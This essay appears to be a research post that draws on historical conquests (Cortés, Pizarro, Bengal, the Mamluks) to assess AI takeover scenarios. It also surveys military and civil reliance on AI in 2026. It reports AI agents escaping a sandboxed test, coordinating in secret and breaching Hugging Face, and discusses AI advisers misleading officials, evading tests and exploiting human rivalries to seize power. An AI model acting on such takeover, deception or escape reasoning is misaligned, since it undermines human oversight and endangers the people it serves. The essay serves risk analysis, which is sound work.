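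### Peru, 1532 to 1572

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire had perhaps 10 million people and had just been through an epidemic and a civil war, in which the emperor Atahualpa defeated his brother Huáscar. Pizarro promised he came in peace, but when Atahualpa came to meet him, the Spaniards ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. For months they gave orders to the Incas through him, then killed him.

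By then the Spaniards had found allies. Many people in Cuzco, the capital, had supported Huáscar and welcomed anyone who would drive out Atahualpa's army. Subject peoples such as the Huanca and the Cañari wanted to be rid of Inca rule altogether. The Spaniards governed through puppet emperors, but one of them, Manco Inca, escaped and rebelled in 1536. Kokotajlo recounts that Manco wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and that his followers drifted away. Manco's half-brother Paullu stayed with the Spaniards and replaced him as puppet emperor. The conquerors then fought a civil war among themselves, and Spain did not capture the last Inca stronghold until 1572.

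The allies fared unevenly here too. The Cañari won exemption from tribute. Around 1560 Huanca lords went to court to seek a reward for what they had given the Spaniards over the years, using records kept on knotted strings as evidence. But no ally became an independent power, although some had fought for independence.

### Bengal, 1757 to 1765

The East India Company was a British trading corporation with its own army. Bengal was a rich province of the declining Mughal Empire, and its governor, the nawab, ruled almost independently. In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, seized the Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured it for the Company early the next year and joined a plot by the nawab's courtiers to overthrow him. Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, wanted the throne, and the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers, wanted a ruler who would not threaten their fortune.

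At the battle of Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against roughly 50,000. Mir Jafar commanded a large part of the nawab's army and kept it out of the fighting. He became nawab and owed the Company and its officers enormous payments, including £234,000 for Clive. When he fell behind on the payments, the Company replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who tried to build an army that could resist the Company. War followed in 1763, and Mir Qasim had the heads of the banking family killed. The Company restored Mir Jafar and in 1764 defeated Mir Qasim, the neighbouring ruler of Awadh and the Mughal emperor together. The next year the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Later nawabs kept their title and an allowance.

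The Company could now pay Indian soldiers with Indian money. The blogger Sean Goedecke, drawing on William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy*, writes that the French first trained local soldiers to fight in the European way and that the British copied them. A few thousand such troops could regularly beat far larger armies.

Bengal may be the closest of these cases to a takeover through human rivalries. The Company entered a local power struggle as a useful partner, made itself hard to remove and ended up controlling the treasury. An Indian ruler formally granted it much of its power.

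### The Portuguese ports

Kokotajlo includes Afonso de Albuquerque's campaign in the Indian Ocean because neither plague nor civil war helped Albuquerque. Portugal planned to seize the ports that controlled the region's trade, and he largely succeeded between 1506 and 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes faced opponents with more cannons. He gained allies through local conflicts. The ruler of Cochin, for instance, wanted protection from his stronger neighbour Calicut, and his successors kept the throne as Portuguese clients.

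The Portuguese had the least outside help of these conquerors, but their conquest was also the least complete, since they took ports rather than empires. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, described them as one minor power among many in India, with weak holdings in East Africa and little success in China or Japan.

### From conquistadors to AI

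Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the region when it arrives and is divided by infighting. It needs only slightly better technology and strategy than its opponents, so the AI advisers in his scenario need only a modest advantage.

Kokotajlo doesn't think technology was enough by itself. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. He guesses that they would have lacked the Spaniards' diplomatic and strategic skill, which came from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canaries and several Caribbean islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

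Patel's interview with Sheppard also supports this. One chapter heading calls diplomacy "just as important as technology", and another is about the Aztecs and Incas not learning from each other. Sheppard also credits Europe's reach at sea to the experience captains accumulated over generations of reporting on tides, winds and coastlines.

This explanation is a problem for the comparison, since no AI system has ever conquered anything. Kokotajlo suggests that higher intelligence might give the same benefits as experience. He may be right, but the conquests aren't evidence for this, because nobody thinks the Spaniards won by being more intelligent. He adds that his conclusion is even stronger if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, because they won with fewer advantages, but this follows only if nothing else was helping them.

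### Whether disease did the work

Several readers explained the conquests differently. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the critique that calls Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments unfalsifiable, argued that both empires were defeated by European diseases to which Native Americans had no immunity. He argued that Europeans conquered most of Africa only centuries later because disease did not kill people there in the same way.

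Medical writers often attribute Cortés's victory mainly to smallpox. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* (2022) calls it the "pivotal factor", and *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* gives it more credit than Spanish strategy. Both are broad surveys of disease that cover the conquest in a few lines.

Kokotajlo answered that even if disease destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, a force that had faced odds of 10,000 to 1 would still face odds of 1,000 to 1. Its victory would still need explaining. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because too few people are left to give or carry out orders.

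Both were arguing about a death toll much higher than that of the 1520 epidemic. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* (2024) estimates that the 1520 epidemic killed between a fifth and a third of the population. McCaa reviewed the Spanish and native accounts after another historian, Francis Brooks, had argued that the outbreak was mild. He found that it was several times worse than smallpox in Europe, though it killed fewer than half the people. Much of the population collapse came after the conquest. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) attributes 5 to 8 million deaths to the first epidemic and another 7 to 17 million to the epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576. Those later deaths can't explain why Tenochtitlan fell in 1521, but they may help explain why Spain kept Mexico.

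Kokotajlo at first conceded a caveat, that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. He gave part of his reasoning in the follow-up post. Before reading the first book, a nineteenth-century classic, he predicted that he would come to think Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. He later scored the prediction as correct because Cortés had ruled Mexico through its captive emperor for several months before smallpox arrived.

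This is a weak reason to drop the caveat. The prediction would still be correct if smallpox had tripled Cortés's chances, from 20% to 60%. It also isn't certain that Cortés ruled Mexico in those months. The claim comes from his own letters to the king, in which he had to justify an illegal expedition, and at least one leading historian rejects it.

Tlaxcala joined the Spaniards in September 1519, and smallpox reached the coast only in April or May 1520, so disease did not create the alliance. But the Spaniards lost Tenochtitlan in June 1520, before smallpox reached the city, and took it only after the epidemic. By then they also had support from Tetzcoco and 13 small warships on the lake, so comparing the two attempts doesn't isolate the effect of disease.

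McCaa's evidence suggests that much of the damage smallpox did was political. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, about eighty days after he took power. A new Mexica ruler normally raided subject towns to keep them obedient, but Cuitlahuac's young successor had no time for this, and Cortés won over many of the towns one by one. Smallpox also killed rulers allied with the Spaniards, including Maxixcatzin. Cortés, who commanded a few hundred soldiers, was now choosing local rulers. He told the Spanish king that he had been asked to appoint successors because so many lords were dying.

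Something similar happened in Peru. Smallpox probably reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed the previous emperor, whose sons then fought over the succession. Yet the survey that stresses disease also estimates that the population fell by less than a fifth, from about 10 million in 1532 to 8.3 million around 1550. When Pizarro arrived, the empire was still very large but divided.

It therefore seems better to keep the original caveat than to withdraw it. Disease was not essential to this kind of conquest, since the East India Company took Bengal without a new epidemic. But in the two most spectacular cases, a disaster had just removed or divided the leadership. AI systems might not have to wait long for a similar crisis, because wars and succession disputes are common. Still, a stable, well-led country would be a harder target than the Inca Empire was in 1532.

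### Who was using whom

The historian Matthew Restall doubts that Cortés ruled Mexico. He rejects much of the familiar story in *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, according to a review by Cañizares-Esguerra. In Restall's account, the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula, a city that had recently left their alliance for the Aztecs. Restall argues that the emperor Montezuma was never a prisoner and kept the Spaniards near his zoo as curiosities that added to his prestige. He describes the final siege as mainly a war between native factions, and Cortés as a mediocre captain whose later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly. According to Kirkus Reviews, Restall also thinks that Montezuma hoped to use the newcomers to strengthen his own rule.

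The native accounts that help to correct Cortés's version are also biased. Alva Ixtlilxochitl's editors point out that each city's histories exaggerate its own part in the victory, often because the writers hoped for a reward from the king. Alva Ixtlilxochitl presents his great-great-grandfather as the ally whose help was second only to God's, while the Tlaxcalan histories give that place to Maxixcatzin. Historians may never settle how far Cortés directed his native allies in 1521 and how far they directed him.

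If Restall is even partly right, superior cunning explains less than Kokotajlo believes. The case for a takeover through human rivalries could still hold, and might even become easier to make, because the Spaniards would not have needed to outwit anyone. Tlaxcala, the Tetzcoco princes and Montezuma each thought they were using the Spaniards, and each was partly right for a while. An AI system might likewise gain power by being useful to several factions that each believed they controlled it.

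The Spaniards were 1% of the winning side, but they ended up ruling. In Mexico, this seems to be mostly because of what happened after the siege. More Spaniards kept arriving, each with a claim to land or labour that the Spanish Crown might enforce, while epidemics kept killing their allies, so the Spaniards were the only group in the coalition that was growing. AI systems could grow much faster after a victory, because people can copy them, but somebody would first have to build the data centres to run the copies.

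In the follow-up discussion, Kokotajlo argues that a people is conquered once it has no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. By that standard, Tlaxcala's decision in 1520 may have mattered more than the siege, although Tlaxcala looked like the stronger partner at the time.

The cases also show that conquests that depend on allies can be quick. Mexico fell in less than three years, and the Spaniards relied on alliances for nearly all of that time. Pizarro captured Atahualpa in an afternoon, but Spain needed another forty years to secure Peru.

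### Armed servants

Unlike the conquistadors, who came from abroad, an AI system that runs a country's drones would start out serving that country. Egypt in 1250 is a possible precedent for this, though neither Kokotajlo's essay nor Patel's introduction offers one. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub had bought large numbers of boys and young men, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and had them trained as elite soldiers called Mamluks. He trusted them more than his relatives' troops because they had no family or land in Egypt and owed their position to him.

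In 1249 a French crusade invaded Egypt, and the sultan died while the crusaders were advancing on Cairo. The Mamluks did much to defeat them, and the Egyptians captured the French king. The new sultan, Turanshah, began giving his own followers the posts that his father's Mamluks expected, and in May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. They ruled first through the old sultan's widow and then through one of their own commanders, who for a time kept a child of the old dynasty as nominal co-ruler. Mamluks governed Egypt until 1517.

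The order of events resembles that in the border war described earlier. An invasion made the Mamluks indispensable, and they seized power when their employer tried to replace them. But the Mamluks already had weapons and shared barracks, a language and an obvious common interest. It is much less clear whether separate AI systems would share an interest.

Revolts by armed servants can also fail. In 1857 a large part of the East India Company's Indian army in the north rebelled. The British crushed the revolt by the following year, using reinforcements from Britain and Indian troops who had stayed loyal, many of them from the Punjab. Turanshah had no comparable force to turn to. The contrast supports Forethought's advice that governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, but only if the different suppliers' systems would not rebel together.

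### Failures

Kokotajlo anticipates the complaint that he picked only successes. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, he replies, so there is no long list of similar empires that the Spaniards failed to conquer. He also guessed that a third case must exist from the same period before he had heard of Albuquerque. The reply works for empires. Against other opponents, Europeans with similar weapons often did badly:

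| Attempt | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida, 1528 | About 300 men marched inland | Four survived |
| Hernando de Soto in south-eastern North America, 1539 to 1543 | More than 600 men | About half died, and the rest left |
| Spain against the Maya, from the 1520s | Repeated expeditions | The last Maya kingdom held out until 1697 |
| Spain against the Mapuche of southern Chile, from about 1550 | Armies, forts and towns | A revolt in 1598 drove the Spaniards out of most of the south, and the Mapuche kept their independence until the 1880s |

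One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that the Maya held out longer because they were more fragmented, with no emperor to kidnap and no capital whose fall would end the war. If so, division does not always make people easier to conquer. The Spaniards did best where discontented rivals surrounded a single centre of power worth seizing. Most modern states also have such a centre, with one chain of command and one treasury, and an AI adviser inside it would not need to kidnap a leader to take control.

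### Reinforcements and hardware

Cortés appears to have received many reinforcements, although Kokotajlo describes him as cut off from resupply and the conquests as nearly complete without support from home. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 500 men landed and about 1,000 took part in the final siege. Many died in the flight from Tenochtitlan in June 1520, so at least half of those 1,000 must have arrived later. Many had come with Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba sent to arrest Cortés in 1520. Cortés defeated him and recruited his men. Ships kept arriving, which allowed the Spaniards to recover from disasters like the flight from Tenochtitlan.

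The Aztecs could not reach the Spanish base in Cuba, but an AI system would have no homeland beyond human reach. If an early takeover attempt failed, people could shut the system down and examine what had happened. Its best substitute for a distant base would be copies of itself in a rival country's data centres, so the system, like the Spanish, would depend on divisions between the people it was trying to conquer.

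AI systems also differ greatly from an army that brings its own weapons, because they run on hardware that their possible opponents own and could shut off. Tlaxcala had similar power over the Spanish survivors in the summer of 1520, when it was feeding and sheltering them, but chose not to use it because it feared Tenochtitlan more. A government at war might make the same choice about its AI systems. The difference is greater before any conflict starts, because developers can test AI systems in as many invented situations as they like, while Montezuma had no such way to test Cortés. These tests would fail only if the systems could tell them apart from real opportunities to seize power.

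### Learning from the precedents

The Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, while Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out. In the follow-up post, Kokotajlo lists what better-informed defenders might have done. The Aztecs could have ambushed the Spaniards on the narrow causeways into the city, used long pikes against cavalry and tried to kill opponents instead of capturing them for sacrifice. The Incas could have kept Pizarro on the far side of their forts, come armed to their meeting with him and ignored the orders of a captive emperor.

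He thinks that if the Aztecs had been able to watch the Spaniards in Spain and the Caribbean for twenty years, they would have crushed Cortés and much larger invasions after him, and any conquest would have taken hundreds of years. This is a large concession for an argument about AI, because officials today can read about these conquests and how an AI system might repeat them. But AI systems have been trained on the same books, and people have no past encounter with a far more capable AI system to learn from.

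The Mapuche managed to learn during their war with the Spanish. Lautaro, a young captive who had looked after the Spanish governor's horses, escaped knowing how cavalry fought and what tired it out. In 1553 he led the army that defeated and killed the governor. The Mapuche later became skilled horsemen.

Indian rulers had dealt with Europeans for more than 250 years by the time of Plassey, but their knowledge of them did not prevent conquest. Patel and Sheppard also discuss why Mughal India could not play the European powers off against each other. Siam did this in the nineteenth century and kept its independence between British Burma and French Indochina, although it gave up a good deal of territory. But Siam had one government that could decide whom to favour. In eighteenth-century India, rival princes sought help from rival European companies, so the companies had as many chances to play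 the princes off against each other. The princes also had fewer European partners to choose from after the British captured Pondicherry, the main French base, in 1761. When Mir Qasim went to war with the Company two years later, it had no strong European rival he could turn to.

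## How far armed forces and governments depend on AI

A government that wants to switch off an untrustworthy AI system has to be able to fight and govern without it. No major power is publicly known to have lost that ability. Armed forces have handed some jobs to AI much faster than others, and robot armies, which appear in many takeover stories, are among the slowest military uses of AI to arrive.

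| Job | What AI systems did in 2026 | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Drafted plans, summaries and reports | Decided whether to follow them |
| Intelligence analysis | Sorted, translated and combined sources | Checked the results, unevenly |
| Target selection | Proposed targets, up to thousands a day | Approved strikes |
| Control of weapons | Guided some drones on the last stretch to a target | Launched and piloted the drones, and crewed nearly everything else |
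| Starting or ending a fight | Nothing publicly known, except automatic defence against incoming missiles | Made the decision |

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States and Ukraine. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that China's army has been looking to use language models throughout its command and intelligence systems, but outsiders know little about how much progress it has made.

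### Advice and intelligence analysis

Software spreads quickly because it doesn't require new factories. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had integrated a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes a trial in which Marines at sea used AI to go through thousands of foreign articles, images and videos. Two officers said this was far faster than doing the work by hand.

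The best-known failure happened in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. An intelligence report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to help write this up as a standard intelligence report, which spread through the armed forces. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

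The plan was to board the ship, not attack it, but one of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Feng (2026) writes that CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

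The episode matters here because people with weapons acted on the chatbot's mistake, though nobody has suggested that it was trying to start a war. The report's familiar format made it look as if an analyst had done the usual work, and officials checked the evidence only after the operation had begun. A system that lied on purpose could pick a claim that was harder to check. CNN found that military and intelligence offices use many different AI systems, with no common standard for verifying their output. The lack of a standard makes mistakes easier to miss, but the variety of systems means that no single one controls what every office sees.

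### Choosing targets

The main American targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports an intelligence official's figures for how many targets the military could process each day. The number rose from fewer than 100 to 1,000 with image-recognition software, and to 5,000 once Anthropic's Claude was added to the system.

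If a careful check of one target takes ten minutes, two or three people working eight-hour shifts could check 100 targets a day, but 5,000 would take more than 100 people. Without more staff, each check has to become shorter, until approval is little more than a formality. American forces haven't sustained a pace of 5,000 targets a day. They struck about 13,000 in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day, although Military Times reports more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

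In late February an American missile hit an Iranian school, killing well over 100 people, most of them children. Many critics blamed AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a later investigation found that staff had missed an analyst's note about the school and that the military's computer systems weren't connected to each other. According to The Decoder, AI is supposed to fix these faults, so a human failure can become a reason to rely more on AI.

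The same war tested whether a government can drop an AI supplier. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI because Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's tools to help attack Iran within hours of President Trump's announcement that the government would stop using them. This suggests that commanders would rather keep a system their government has rejected than change it on the day of an attack, though a few hours is too short to show that the military couldn't manage without Claude.

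Opposing sides may also use the same AI. Schuler notes that in September Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to track American naval forces and compile material for targeting them.

### Control of weapons

In the war in Ukraine, both sides produce millions of drones a year, and nearly all of them have human pilots. The main advance in AI control is terminal guidance, which keeps a drone flying towards a target its pilot has chosen if jamming cuts the radio link. Steckler's Carnegie study cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. A side without it might need to send about five times as many drones as its enemy to reach the same number of targets. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each.

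Pilots can also keep control of drones despite jamming by steering them through long fibre-optic cables. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Some drones can coordinate as a group, but at least one pilot still controls them. The head of a Ukrainian company that makes autonomous drones called the state of such swarms "overstated".

The introduction to Jacobin's interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), says that militaries increasingly use AI to direct weapons with minimal human oversight. This claim is easier to reconcile with the evidence from Ukraine if "direct" includes choosing targets. AI helped choose missile targets in Iran, while in Ukraine it mostly helps drones reach their targets.

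The Pentagon's rules require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rules don't define "appropriate", so the Pentagon could allow much more autonomy without breaking them.

The United States is also reorganising its forces around autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes as the military's 12th combatant command. Each service will create its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo from the end of November sets a target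 of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

International rules for autonomous weapons will probably arrive later than the American command. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing them. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The American command could be a year old before the experts finish, even if they finish on time.

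### Authority to start or end a fight

For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to react. People decide when to turn these guns on and what they may shoot at. No government is publicly known to have let an AI system decide whether to begin a war or accept a ceasefire.

Nuclear launch is the most important case. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in control. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system, built to order a retaliatory launch if an attack had killed the leadership. They also suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. By most accounts, though, the Soviet system left the last step to a few officers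 in a bunker.

A promise to keep people in charge of launch decisions also doesn't cover the information they use to decide. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If AI systems had produced the warning, the estimate of its reliability and the list of options, the president's decision would depend heavily on those systems.

Simulated crises give some idea of how language models might behave in such a role. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games, but all-out attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the violence.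 GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

These results come from a small number of games with older models, which may have treated the crises as fiction. The models also played leaders, whereas real officials use them as assistants. Their reluctance to make concessions is still relevant to a takeover through human rivalries, because an AI adviser that never recommends concessions could prolong a war, and with it the army's dependence on AI, even if it was not trying to gain power.

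### Why competition could deepen dependence

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". American officials made a similar argument to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reporters. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, some in the administration asked what China would do, because they feared losing a lead they estimated at about six months. This is the reasoning in the game described earlier, in which two states decide whether to grant AI systems authority.

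Competition among suppliers also lets a military choose the one that asks for the fewest restrictions. Anthropic lost its contract after insisting on limits. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without those limits, though both faced criticism and resignations.

Militaries may eventually take people out of decisions altogether in order to act faster. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the former Army Ranger Paul Scharre described a possible "battlefield singularity", a point at which war moves too fast for people to follow. If one side's drones react in a second and the other side's wait a minute for approval, the slower side has to stop requiring approval or lose its drones. But Scharre expects this shift to take decades.

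An August 2026 LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, collects takeover stories that rely on killer robots. In Cotra's version, an AI company's agents take over more and more of its work until they control the development of future AI systems. By then, governments and armies may depend fully on those systems, which could use that dependence to seize hard power.

### Steckler's reply

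Jake Steckler, the former US Army aviation officer who wrote the Carnegie study, thinks this is very unlikely. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, accepts that AI agents which escape their test environments and break into companies are a serious concern. But an armed takeover would also require AI systems that wanted one and were physically able to defeat or deter armies, and people careless enough to let them. He describes three ways they might gain hard power, which they could also combine:

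- They take control of existing weapons, most likely AI-enabled drones that the military has built and handed over to them.
- They build their own weapons, in automated factories or by persuading people to do the manufacturing.
- They get armies not to fight, by threatening or persuading leaders to order their forces to stand down, or by controlling something as dangerous as the American nuclear arsenal.

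Steckler's main objection is to the first of these. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. It operates thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People operate most of this equipment, keep it physically secure and don't connect it to the internet. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

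AI systems could take over such an army only after the military replaced much of its equipment with technology that doesn't yet exist. Today's AI-enabled drones mostly use narrow software rather than general-purpose models, and people have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

Armed forces are also slow to replace old technology. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it decades later.

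Steckler argues that a takeover needs many unlikely things to happen, and that overcoming the physical obstacles would take long enough for people to become more alert to the danger. He doesn't think any one obstacle is insurmountable. He also worries that dramatic takeover stories will lead officials to dismiss AI safety, even though work on present military risks would also help prevent more extreme ones.

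The Carnegie study supports the point about delay with a longer list of barriers: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, manufacturing, testing, integration into units, and the human approvals that every mission needs. The Army took twelve years to introduce a new fitness test. The Replicator programme, launched in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years but delivered only hundreds in that time. In 2024, during fighting with Houthi forces from Yemen, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

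Steckler wrote both works, so they are not independent evidence. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, gives him some separate support. It reports that the Pentagon has removed many of its own obstacles to AI over 18 months, but argues that AI will stay in a handful of offices unless the military also builds up its policy, workforce and infrastructure.

### What a long war would change

Steckler's examples of slow replacement come mostly from peacetime or from wars that didn't threaten the survival of the United States. Ukraine has changed much faster. Testing and approving an unmanned system there took one to two years before 2022, and now it can take as little as two weeks. By late 2025 Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day. When Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the risk of new equipment failing, the soldier replied that "if something goes bad, we simply stop using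 it".

An army can replace much of the way it fights within a few years if it might otherwise lose. But the weapons Ukraine adopted so quickly were mostly cheap drones with human pilots. The war sped up the adoption of new weapons much more than the transfer of control to AI. The soldier's rule would also do little against a misaligned system that performed well, because nothing would seem to have gone wrong.

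The Carnegie study concludes that total war with a power such as China would lower most, but not all, of the barriers. Small drones can't carry the computers and batteries that the best AI needs, and onboard object-recognition software performs about 30% worse than laboratory versions. The United States also depends on China for many drone parts. One manufacturer said that building drones without Chinese components was "literally 100 times more expensive". A short war could end before factories caught up.

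The delay is therefore a good reason to doubt an armed takeover in the next year or two, especially one that begins in peacetime. It is a weaker reason to doubt a takeover at the end of a long war, as in the rivalry argument. Fast AI progress could shorten the delay by improving designs and planning, but new drones would still need batteries, motors and trained units.

Slow replacement also limits the adoption of AI in weapons more than its use for advice. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, contrasts AI with laser-guided bombs and early networked command systems, which spent years in trials during the Cold War. A new model can reach Pentagon offices in four days, and the military doesn't have to retire an aircraft such as the A-10 first.

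### Most weapons or only the decisive ones

An AI system wouldn't need to control every weapon to take over a country, because if it controlled the air defences, satellite communications and missile warnings, the remaining forces might be unable to coordinate. Some powerful weapons may also become autonomous early. The Carnegie study predicts that large unmanned aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets will soon be capable of autonomy, because they have room for bigger computers and better sensors than small drones.

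Crewed equipment also depends on outside systems. A helicopter that never connects to the internet still needs fuel, spare parts and a destination. The personnel who prepared to board the Chinese ship were under human command and had working equipment, but they were acting on a false report. Steckler's inventory is strong evidence that AI systems couldn't seize most of the arsenal, but it is less informative about whether they could mislead the people who operate it.

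It would be hard to keep deceiving soldiers, though, because they talk to each other, watch the news and see what they have hit. Once they realised they had been deceived, they would still have their weapons. To hold power for years, AI systems would need either robots that could defeat those soldiers or people who kept obeying after the deception was discovered. Steckler's argument is therefore strongest against AI systems that try to fight alone. Kokotajlo's AI advisers don't need to control helicopters remotely as long as the crews obey a government that follows AI advice.

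The argument that takeover would require many unlikely steps can understate the risk if the same event would make several steps more likely. Suppose a takeover requires four steps, each with a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all four happen is 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a long war, and that each step has an 80% chance with a war and a 17.5% chance without one. Each step still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of all four is about 8%, ten times as high. These numbers are invented, but Steckler's own study of total war suggests that a war would weaken many of the obstacles he describes at the same time. His three routes to hard power are also alternatives, so AI systems would need only one of them to work.

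### Civil government

In civil government, AI mainly handles paperwork, which matters because officials and legislators supervise the state largely through documents. The Pentagon uses AI to write reports that Congress requires. Congress relies on these reports to hold the military to account, but it isn't clear how the department checks them for errors (*Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, 2026). The Pentagon is also testing AI that manages the classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). If AI systems did both jobs without close review, they would influence what legislators learned about the armed forces, including how much those forces used AI.

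Officials can follow bad software for years without being forced to. The Dutch tax authority used an automated risk score to help decide which childcare benefit claims to investigate, and it wrongly accused more than 20,000 parents of fraud. The parents struggled to be heard, but journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in 2021. The software was far simpler than today's AI and had no aims of its own.

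Police use AI mostly to find people and write reports. In London, cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. Some American police departments use software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. Officers still decide whether to arrest someone and make the arrest themselves, so a government that lost confidence in these systems could switch them off and keep its police force. That force would be smaller, however, if the government had cut officers because the software seemed to make them unnecessary.

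## Whether AI systems can work together and win human allies

People still fly helicopters, load drones and make arrests, so an AI system trying to take power would need many human allies. It would also need other AI systems to help it, or at least not to interfere. If each army's AI systems exposed plots by the enemy's AI systems, people could remain in charge even after a terribly destructive war.

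### Agents that were meant to work alone

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, showed that AI systems can cooperate without permission. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) to test how well they could break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. It also unknowingly gave some of them impossible tasks, in which the flaw didn't lead to the data.

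Agents stuck on these tasks noticed traces of each other in a shared service for installing software and turned it into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR with help from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face and gained deep access to its servers.

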